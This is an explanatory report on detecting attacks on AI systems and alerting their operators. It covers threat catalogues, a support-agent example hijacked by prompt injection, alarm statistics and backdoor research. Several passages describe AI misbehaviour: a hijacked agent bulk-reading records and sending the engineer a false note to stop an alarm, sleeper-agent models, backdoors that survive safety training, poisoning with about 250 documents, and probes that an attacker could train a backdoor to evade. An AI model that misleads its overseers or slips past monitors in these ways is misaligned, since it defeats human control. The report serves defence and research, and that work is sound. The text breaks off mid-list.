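# Detecting cyberattacks on AI systems and warning the people and machines that run them

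## What can be attacked in an AI system, and what an alarm does

An AI system is a trained model together with everything it needs to do a job: the data it learned from, the software and computers that run it, the text it reads, the accounts it can use and the people who look after it. A cyberattack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to steal, alter, misdirect or disable any of these. Many such attacks are decades old and would work just as well against a payroll database, while others work only if there is a model to copy or mislead. Defenders hope to notice attacks through alerts, which are messages that some recorded activity may be an attack. An alert does little good unless it reaches a person or program that can act on it in time.

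Three public lists supply most of the vocabulary for these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it misbehave, extract private information from it, or get round the limits its owner has set on its use. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or the documents and web pages the model will read, or may only be able to send queries. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which divides attacks into stages called tactics, such as "Initial Access" and "Exfiltration", and lists the techniques attackers use in each. MITRE modelled the form of ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. *Securing AI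 Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, has a narrower scope and lists the ways someone could steal a leading model.

ATLAS changes fastest, and new releases now come out monthly. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, attribute more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to one partnership with banks, security firms and other companies, which had agents as a main focus. Each technique is graded by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" and "realized" are stronger grades. The grades help readers tell laboratory results from attacks that criminals use regularly.

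### A support agent, part by part

Suppose a furniture retailer sets up an AI agent to answer its customers. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, a shell or email, to carry out tasks over many steps.) The retailer downloads a free model, trains it a little further on old support conversations and runs it on rented computers. The agent reads customers' messages and the company's help pages, looks up orders, issues small refunds and sends email. Two engineers and a dozen support staff monitor it.

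Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers of large models collect more text from the public web than anyone could read, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may need to control only a relatively small portion of it. Finding the planted items afterwards may be very hard. As one easy check, a dataset's publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and downloaders can compare it with the hash of their own copy. This catches tampering (unauthorised change to an AI system's data, weights, code or instructions) after publication, but not poison that was already in the file. The retailer's own training set is also exposed because it consists of support conversations, half of which is text written by strangers.

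Attackers can also target the model weights, the file of numbers that defines a trained model. Whoever has the file can run or alter the model. Someone may have added a backdoor before the retailer downloaded it, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, perhaps an odd phrase. Attackers can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by interfering with the model directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Ordinary scanners can find malicious code packed in with a model file, but this kind of backdoor is in the numbers themselves, and finding it takes new methods. The retailer can't count on its own extra training to remove the backdoor, because researchers have found some that survive further training by downstream users and some that survive safety training. The source of the download also matters, since Hugging Face, a widely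 used site for sharing models, suffered an intrusion in July 2026.

Theft is the other danger to weights, though hardly to these. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has released it publicly. The retailer's further-trained version is slightly different because its additional training text came from customers. Models memorise some of their training text, and attackers can sometimes extract it.

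If a company sells access to a private model, an attacker can also copy the model's abilities without stealing its file. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model many queries and trains another model on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues focus on a related attack, model extraction, in which queries reveal details of the model's design or parameters. Research they cite shows that exact extraction is impossible in general, but a distiller only needs a model that answers about as well. Limiting queries and checking for suspicious ones make copying harder, but a determined attacker with money can get around both.

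Code libraries also come from outside. A compromised supplier is a firm or software project whose product carries an attack into its customers' systems. This problem long predates AI, but AI has added new kinds of supplier, who collect and score data, train models or write plug-ins.

The rented computers are open to intrusion, which is unauthorised entry into the computers, accounts or networks on which an AI system runs. An intruder may exploit outdated software or log in with a stolen credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system). The intruder's next targets are specific to AI, and MITRE lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines among the likely ones.

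The retailer's security problems differ most from ordinary ones in the text its agent reads. Prompt injection means hostile instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw that lets attackers slip database commands into a web form. They separate attacks by the model's own user, such as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions), from indirect injection, where a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim. This distinction is hard to apply to a support agent, because its users are strangers and its job is to read their messages. Since no current defence stops every injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that some will succeed.

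The harm from a successful injection depends on the agent's tools and credentials. MITRE notes that agents commonly hold more permissions than standard user accounts. An attacker who hijacks the support agent doesn't need to break into the order database, because the agent already has access to it, and the database log will show permitted requests made with a valid credential. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. Those techniques are a good place for a defender with limited time to start monitoring.

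Finally, attackers can deceive, bribe or threaten the staff, or get an accomplice hired. A dishonest insider misuses access that the company granted on purpose. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In this example, the support staff can read customers' files, and the two engineers can replace the model.

### How much of this needs a model

Intrusion, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and dishonest insiders are ordinary computer security problems. Data poisoning, backdoors in weights, prompt injection and distillation are possible only because the system contains a model. Weight theft is an ordinary crime, except that the thief takes a model's weights.

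Most of the catalogued tactics and routes for attacking AI systems are not specific to AI. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The exceptions are "AI Model Access" and "AI Attack Staging" (preparing an attack for the particular model, for instance by training a stand-in). Of the 38 routes RAND lists for stealing model weights, five are specific to AI. These counts slightly understate what is new, because a familiar tactic can involve an unfamiliar technique. In both ATT&CK and ATLAS, "Persistence" means keeping a foothold after defenders reboot machines and change passwords. MITRE explains that in an AI system this often means leaving behind poisoned data or an altered model, which changing passwords won't remove.

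RAND's count also reflects the scope of its 2024 study, which covered theft of the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, and left out poisoning, most prompt injection, and other threats to a model's integrity. The study drew on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND used the experts' opinions in scoring, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each of five grades of attacker, and derived five security levels from the scores. The scores are averages of judgements that differed widely on spies, suppliers and physical access. They may well be too low, since the public record, as RAND warns, holds only a subset of real attacks.

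Nothing has replaced those levels, but two later works extend them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) applies the same scheme to the know-how behind models, with 44 routes and a parallel set of five levels that build on the ones for weights. The difference between weights and know-how matters for alarms because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them means a large transfer that somebody can watch for or block. A valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so there may be nothing to record.

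The other extension is a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's top level into requirements that a company could build to. They assume an opponent comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. They include a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, which should hold even if every other defence has failed and should also give an alarm more time to work. They cover poisoned inputs and distillation from outputs, which RAND's study of weight theft treated lightly or not at all. They also count a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider, though version 0.1 has no measures specific to that case. They concede that the best available methods of screening incoming data for hostile content are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

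Companies may also have little commercial reason to look for attacks. IFP's policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign power that plants backdoors for use in wartime. These backdoors do not reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

### One alert, from record to response

NIST's advice on incidents used to describe four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards (Larson, 2025, *NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3*). In April 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues) replaced that scheme. NIST now ties incident response to all six functions of its general security framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover (NIST, 2025). A single alert is still easiest to follow through the four phases in order.

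Suppose a customer sends the retailer's agent a question at two in the morning and attaches a document containing hidden instructions. The agent opens the document and looks up 300 customer records over the next four minutes, when a normal conversation needs one or two.

Any alarm depends on telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity, such as logins, network traffic and agent actions. Each part of a system produces different records.

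| Part | Attack | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | File fingerprints; who added which documents |
| Model weights | Alteration, theft | Fingerprint of the stored file; large outgoing transfers |
| Code libraries | Compromised supplier | Installed versions; unexpected network connections |
| Serving computers | Intrusion | Logins, running programs, network traffic |
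| Query interface | Distillation attack | Number and pattern of queries per account |
| Text the agent reads | Prompt injection | Saved inputs; the agent's actions afterwards |
| Tools and credentials | Hijacked agent, stolen key | Tool calls; time and place of each credential's use |
| Staff | Deception, dishonest insider | Access outside a person's job; colleagues' reports |

An unrecorded event cannot raise an alert. If the retailer logs only the agent's replies to customers, the night's 300 look-ups go unrecorded and none of the later steps happen.

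Detection turns records into alerts, in one of two broad ways. Known-pattern detection, also called signature detection, compares activity with traces of earlier attacks, such as a malicious file's fingerprint or a web address that criminals have used before. It seldom mistakes harmless activity for an attack if the pattern is specific, but it misses attacks that aren't yet on the list. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal activity. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless oddities, and its accuracy depends on how normal activity is defined. InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* explains that this definition is statistical. The distinction between the two methods is old. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) is still the institute's final guide to the subject, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

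Defenders have plenty of ready-made detection methods for ordinary attacks. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October 2026 version offers 703 detection strategies for company networks and 1,770 analytics. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) describes a detection strategy as a general approach to spotting a technique, and an analytic as the detection logic for one particular platform. Hostile instructions to a model are harder to catch with patterns, because an attacker can phrase the same order in endless ways. In the retailer's case, the document matches no known pattern. The 300 look-ups do set off the anomaly detector, because a support agent has a narrow job and they stand out from its normal activity. The same detector would have little normal activity to compare against for a general assistant that does something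 different every hour.

Three numbers describe how well a detector performs. The detection rate is the share of attack events that raise an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real attack. It can be very low even when the other two numbers are excellent, because harmless events far outnumber attacks.

The alert about the 300 look-ups goes to triage, which sorts alerts by how likely they are to be real and how serious they are. A program does the first pass. It rates this alert as medium because bulk look-ups can be innocent (last month an engineer ran a report through the agent's account), but customer records are sensitive. On its own, the alert would wait until morning.

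Correlation changes the rating by combining several weak signals into one judgement that an attack is under way. The network log shows the agent contacting a web address it has never used before, and one of the 300 records belongs to a customer who doesn't exist. The engineers planted that record as a decoy, which is a fake file, credential or system (a fake system is called a honeypot) that no legitimate user would touch, so any use of it signals an attack. Correlation helps only if the signals are reasonably independent. Three alerts with a single cause, such as a badly designed overnight report, amount to one alert. An overnight report might explain the volume and even the decoy, but it wouldn't need to contact an unfamiliar address.

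The program now pages an engineer, which means calling a responsible person at once, at any hour, because of an alert. Paging can do harm that doesn't appear in the logs, because an engineer woken for nothing three nights in a row will be slower on the fourth. This time the engineer looks at the decoy and the strange address and starts containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading, for example by cutting network access or cancelling credentials. Cancelling the agent's credential ends the look-ups within seconds. But it also stops support for every honest customer, so companies hesitate to let a program do it without approval. The engineer also has to remove the hostile document. If it is in the files that the agent consults, the agent will read it again as soon as it has a new credential.

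### Why one attack can involve both people and machines

Human operators are the staff who receive alerts and may act on them. Digital operators are programs or AI agents that do the same. In the example, the engineer is a human operator and the program that did the triage is a digital one. A company might give the triage to an AI agent, which can read the attached document and judge whether it looks hostile. The attraction is speed, since the look-ups took four minutes and a person would need most of that time to get to a laptop.

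An attack can pass between people and machines because each acts on messages from the other. Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs the model reading it in an email program to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. Some of those contacts have models reading their mail and others read it themselves, so the attack can spread through both. An attack can also start with a person. For example, a support worker gives away a password, and an intruder uses it to edit the instructions of the company's AI agent. The agent then writes to customers, who have good reason to trust messages sent in the company's name.

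The same trick can work on defenders' own tools. An AI agent that does triage has to read suspicious material, which may contain instructions for it. Vassilev and colleagues note that model-based detectors are also vulnerable to attack, and that their failures may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. If the retailer builds its triage agent on the same downloaded model as its support agent, a document that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other, and a backdoor in the weights would be present in both. An attacker can also mislead the human operators. The support agent has an email account, so whoever controls the agent can send the engineer a note claiming that the 300 look-ups were a scheduled report. The page, and any message that cancels it, should therefore go through a channel that the agent cannot write to.

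## What theory says an alarm can and cannot detect

A detector can catch nearly every attack even when almost all of its alerts are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why with a short calculation.

Axelsson considered a small network of a few dozen computers that writes a million log records a day. If attackers attempt two intrusions a day and each one affects ten records, then 20 of the million records come from intrusions, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. The figure of ten records comes from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in logs. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day because real figures were hard to get.

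Tests of a detector measure its detection rate and its false alarm rate, but an engineer who receives an alert needs to know the precision. Bayes' rule connects them through the base rate. The chance that an event is both hostile and flagged is the base rate times the detection rate. The chance that it is harmless and flagged is the share of harmless events times the false alarm rate. Every alert falls into one of these groups, so

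precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

Take a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which sound excellent. A day's million events then divide like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |

Of the 1,019 alerts, 19 are real, a precision just under 2%. Perfect detection would add one real alert and barely change that figure. The false alarm rate matters far more because there are 50,000 harmless events for each hostile one. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise only 19 false alarms a day, a rate of about 0.002%.

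The absence of an alarm is less reassuring than it seems. Only one of the 998,981 unflagged events is hostile, but 99.998% of all events were harmless to begin with.

Axelsson proposed a target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with a detection rate of 70%, which makes 58% of alerts real. In published tests of the time, several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, and the anomaly detectors missed the target by more than the signature detectors did. Those results are old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited this arithmetic and argued that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as true ones.

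The calculation depends on what counts as an event, a question Axelsson left for later work. An intrusion that touches ten records gives a detector ten chances to catch it. If the detector flags each hostile record only 20% of the time, and its misses are independent, it still detects 89% of such intrusions. So a defender can accept a detector that misses most hostile records if it raises far fewer false alarms.

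### Combining weak signals

Bayes' rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of an attack after a signal are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the signal is during an attack than during harmless activity. The detector above has a likelihood ratio of 950 (95% divided by 0.1%), so its signal raises the odds of an attack from 1:50,000 to about 1:53.

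Three much weaker detectors could replace it. Each flags half of all hostile events and 1% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. Any one alone would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. If the three are independent, their ratios multiply to 125,000, and when all three fire, the odds that an event is hostile rise from 1:50,000 to about 2.5:1. Independence here means that among harmless events, one detector firing doesn't change the chance that the others fire, and that the same holds among hostile events. On an average day, all three fire together on one harmless event and two or three hostile ones.

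The three signals coincide in only an eighth of hostile events, so a defender who waits for all of them gains precision but misses 17 or 18 of the day's 20. *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gu, Cárdenas and Lee, 2008) contrasts this "AND" rule with an "OR" rule, which raises an alert if any detector fires and overwhelms the analyst. The paper proposes a likelihood ratio test instead. The defender works out how much more likely the whole pattern of alerts is during an attack than otherwise and compares that ratio with a threshold, so a strong signal can count for more than a weak one.

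Likelihood ratios can't be multiplied when the signals share a cause. Suppose 100 of the day's million events come from a harmless overnight report that sets off all three detectors. Each detector alone looks almost as good as before, since the report adds only 100 false alarms to about 10,000. But all three now fire together on about 101 harmless events a day, along with the same two or three hostile ones. The combined likelihood ratio drops from 125,000 to about 1,240, and the odds are 40 to 1 against an attack. If the three detectors always fired together, the second and third would add nothing, and the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1 against.

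A shared cause among attacks has the opposite effect. If every intrusion that trips one detector trips the others too, all three fire together in half of all hostile events instead of an eighth. Defenders therefore need to measure how often signals coincide in ordinary activity, which they can't learn by testing each detector separately.

### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for raising an alert. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, choose the threshold that minimizes expected cost. They divide the cost of ignoring a real attack by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the result is 500, as in their main example, responding has a lower expected cost than ignoring once the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%.

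At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, reaching those odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100. One of the weak signals above falls short of that, but two independent ones exceed it, with a joint ratio of 2,500.

The threshold should also depend on the response. Suppose needlessly cancelling the support agent's credential costs the furniture retailer as much as 100 needless pages. A missed attack is then only five times as expensive as a needless cancellation, so the odds of an attack should reach 1 to 5 before anyone cancels the credential. Two independent signals bring the odds to 1 to 20, and three bring them to 2.5 to 1. The retailer could therefore sensibly page someone after two signals and cancel the credential after three.

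Ulvila and Gaffney tried their method on a detector modelled on one from a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The simulated network had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions in one day. At a cost ratio of 500, the best setting caught 72% of intrusions and falsely flagged 0.015% of the other sessions, which gives about 31 real alerts and 99 false ones. The best setting also depends on how common intrusions are. It would be cheapest to ignore the alarm if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million were an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 1 in 140 were.

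This seems to contradict Axelsson, who thought that nobody would care about an alarm with 2% precision. At a cost ratio of 500, that alarm is worth answering. Its 1,000 false alerts cost 1,000 units a day, while the 19 hostile events it catches would have cost 9,500 if each were a separate attack. The two analyses differ because Ulvila and Gaffney hold the cost of a false alarm constant. The thousandth false alarm of the day probably costs more than the first, because by then the person answering has stopped looking carefully. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in industrial plants. The costs in Ulvila and Gaffney's analysis are also hard to obtain, since companies are reluctant to share them.

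### Enough time to act

An accurate alert can still come too late. The security writer Winn Schwartau turned this into a formula, which Schwartau (1998) published in *Time-based security explained*. A system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is the time for which its protection holds an attacker up, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. Reaction includes deciding what to do. When a person makes the decision it can take longer than everything else, so it helps to write it separately: an attack must take longer than detection, decision and response together.

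In a later article, Schwartau gives an example in which a detector notices an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying somebody takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and the fix takes two, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau advises companies to assume that P is zero, because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold. The exposure time is then the full 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company should ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

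The retailer's hijacked agent looked up 300 customer records in four minutes, so an engineer working at this pace would arrive after the last look-up. A program could react sooner, or the retailer could slow the attack down. If the order database allowed the agent one look-up every 30 seconds, the 300 would take two and a half hours, and the engineer would arrive after about 18 look-ups. The draft SL5 standard limits outgoing data for the same reason. Copying two terabytes of model weights through a link capped at 10 megabytes a second takes about 56 hours.

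Such delays help only if an alarm comes before them. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, measures delay from the first point of detection and advises that it should equal the guards' response time. A door that the burglar opens before the first sensor goes off gives the guards no extra time. Similarly, the cap on look-ups helps the retailer only if something counts look-ups from the start.

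Old records suggest that defenders often discovered breaches only after data had been stolen. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, searched a public database of 5,856 disclosed breaches up to 2016. Of the 1,795 that involved malware or hacking, 150 had an exact time to discovery, averaging 198 days. Only five had an exact time until data first left the victim. In the four where the two times can be compared precisely, data left between three days and ten months before discovery. This is thin evidence, and a database of disclosed breaches probably omits most of the attacks that defenders stopped in time.

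Farhang and Grossklags also analyse a game in which the defender resets the system to a safe state at regular intervals, and calculate when a reset is worthwhile. Replacing credentials on a schedule is a familiar example. Unlike an alarm, it can cut short an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

### A program that closes gates and a person who takes the hard cases

Programs react quickly, but people understand more of the context. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who studies engineering risk at Stanford, proposes a way to divide the work between them in a talk that the University of Illinois lists as *Warnings and Management of Cyber Attacks and the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. The research began with 18 honeypots, which revealed some characteristics of the visitors they attracted. *Warning and management of cyber threats by a hybrid AI system* (Faber and Paté-Cornell, 2022) describes the model,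 which goes back to Faber's Stanford thesis, *Cyber risk management* (2019).

Faber and Paté-Cornell start from the "kill chain", Lockheed Martin's list of the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to keeping access to the system. They estimate that a signal gives weeks of warning at the first stage, days at the second, minutes at the third and none after that. A defender should therefore act early, although early signals are also the easiest to confuse with ordinary activity.

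The defender opens and closes gates. A gate is a kind of behaviour that the system can allow or block, such as connecting through a certain entry point to a certain address outside working hours. For each gate, the program estimates how likely a visitor is to be a threat and how much the organisation gains or loses by letting visitors through. It updates both estimates by Bayes' rule as visitors come. Normally it opens the gates with a positive expected value and closes the others, though it sometimes has to try a less promising choice to learn more about it.

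The program passes a decision to a person when the possible loss or its uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by the organisation. At first its uncertainty is so high that the person makes every decision, and the program learns from those decisions. According to Faber, the program eventually makes the decisions that have low impact and high confidence.

The 2022 paper illustrates this with 16 gates, one for each combination of two entry points, two ports, two addresses and two times of day. The threat probability ranges from 10% to 70%. The expected values fit a score of 10 for a legitimate visitor and −10 for a threat, so a gate with 10% threats is worth 8 and one with 70% is worth −4. The best policy is to open the eight gates with 30% threats or fewer and close the eight with 50% or more. The program soon learns to handle the gates with the highest and lowest values, but it needs a person's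 help for much longer with those near zero.

The numbers are illustrative and favorable to the program. If the loss from a threat were 500 times the gain from a legitimate visitor, opening a gate would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 visitor in 500 were a threat, and all 16 gates would close. The model also assumes that the defender finds out what kind of visitor came through an open gate. A careful intruder tries to prevent this, and a program that mistakes the intruder for a customer will grow more confident in the wrong answer. Axelsson had already warned that an attacker could train an anomaly detector to accept hostile activity as normal.

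Handing a case to a person also takes time. If the person needs nine minutes and the attack needs four, the gate has to stay shut while the person decides. This disrupts little when the gate affects one unusual visitor, but much more when it is the support agent's only route to the order database.

### Changed files and hidden backdoors

Some checks have almost no false alarms, so the base rate hardly matters. One is comparing cryptographic hashes, which works for both model weights and datasets. A good hash function makes it infeasible to construct a different file with the same hash, so an engineer who compares a weights file's current hash with an earlier one can detect any change, even to a single bit among terabytes.

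This guarantee holds only if the hash function is sound, the earlier fingerprint is genuine and out of the attacker's reach, and the engineer checks the copy that actually runs. File signing helps show that the fingerprint is genuine by tying it to its publisher. A mismatch may also come from an authorised update that nobody recorded. The larger gap, as with poisoned datasets, is that a model will pass every check if it already had a backdoor when its publisher took the fingerprint.

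Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting a model can't always reveal a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model scores well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

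They prove this for two levels of access. If the bank can only send the model inputs and read the answers, the company can put an undetectable backdoor in any model. The backdoor reacts only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The bank therefore has a negligible chance of finding such an input, whether by accident or by searching. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most natural versions of this backdoor also survive further training. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's internals.

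The stronger theorem covers a bank that has everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. Telling the resulting model from an honest one would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also use to build codes. The conclusion depends on the assumption that those problems are hard to solve. This backdoor has a weakness the signature version lacks, because anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can work out the key.

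*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the stronger theorem applies only to networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues did not test it on any real architecture. Later researchers used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical, to extend it to language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies deep networks under a stricter standard, where the backdoor must stay hidden even from a detector with unlimited computing power. So for the models companies download, nobody has shown that a practical attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection. But a clean scan doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, because a scanner can look only for what its makers thought of.

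Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require detecting a backdoor. The client can supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the procedure. This takes the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training, and it helps little when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise. The client can also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which neutralises a backdoor whose triggers are small changes to the input. The noise must be larger than those changes, but too much of it makes the model useless.

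The theorem concerns a trainer who controls the whole process. An attacker who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position, and Kaneko (2026) proves one sense in which this is so in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels (the answers attached to the poisoned examples). The model must then have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can therefore recover any such rule that ordinary training can learn, by running the same procedure.

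Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a sequence of numbers, 10,000 poisoned triggers gave the attacker 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret spread over the whole sequence, the attacker and defender both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had largely memorised the poisoned examples without learning the rule.

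The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but finding them is the hard part. Kaneko tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. It worked well when a trigger consisted of a few phrases that all had to appear together, but with ten phrases, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training, or choose the poisoned inputs to suit the secret.

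Even a backdoor perfectly hidden in a model's weights has to act when it is triggered. If a secret trigger makes the retailer's model look up 300 records, the look-ups appear in the order database's log. The alarm on the agent's behaviour therefore works as well as before, but it can go off only after the attack has begun, so the time condition applies in full.

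## Experiments on detecting tampered data, altered models and stolen weights

Developers would rather find a backdoor before it acts, and the earliest place to look is the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%. That would have made larger models safer, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

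Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. With repeats and some variation in the amount of clean text, this came to 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

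Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes). Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when the attacks had other goals. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, extra training on poisoned examples made two chat models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

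A filter that looks for an unusual amount of bad data will miss the attack. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, enough for about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones, so only about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A filter that flagged 0.1% of harmless documents would flag 155,000 of them along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

The low precision does little harm here, because the developer can delete every flagged document without reading it and lose 0.1% of the data. The filter also doesn't need to catch every poisoned document. An attack with 100 poisoned documents failed, so removing 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped this one, though the filter would have to remove about 400 if the attacker planted 500. Checking documents one by one therefore looks worthwhile even with a mediocre filter, but monitoring the dataset's overall quality does not.

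Souly and colleagues tested whether the attack works but did not run it against a filter. Gibberish is probably easy to filter out, but poison written in fluent prose would be harder. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but they couldn't establish why.

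### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

If poisoned data gets past the filter, the developer or someone who downloads the model can examine it after training. The proof that some backdoors escape every efficient test applies to carefully constructed ones. The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models through ordinary training are cruder, and detectors have done fairly well against them.

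In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tested a simple detector, called a linear probe, on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared and then to write vulnerable code or insult the user. The probe takes as input the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. To build it, the researchers used short dialogues in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one copy and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The researchers did not need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour to build the probe.

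The probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which means that more than 99% of the time, they score a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. This doesn't tell us the false alarm rate at a given threshold. A probe with an AUROC of 99% could still rank 1% of harmless prompts above every dangerous one. On a service that handles a million prompts a day, catching even one dangerous prompt would then require accepting about 10,000 false alarms a day.

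A probe can't detect a backdoor until the trigger arrives, so it can raise an alarm on a running model but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it, and that a different family of models may not show the same signal.

Checking a model for tampering before it is used means looking for a trigger that an attacker may have planted. Older methods search for an input that forces the model to give a particular output. This works for a model that sorts film reviews into good and bad, because there are only two outputs to try. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible responses from a language model grows exponentially with their length, so a scanner that doesn't know which response the attacker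 chose has far too many to try.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets round this by making the model give up its own poison. Language models memorise some of their training text, and Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner works as follows:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, which tends to make the model repeat fragments of its training data.
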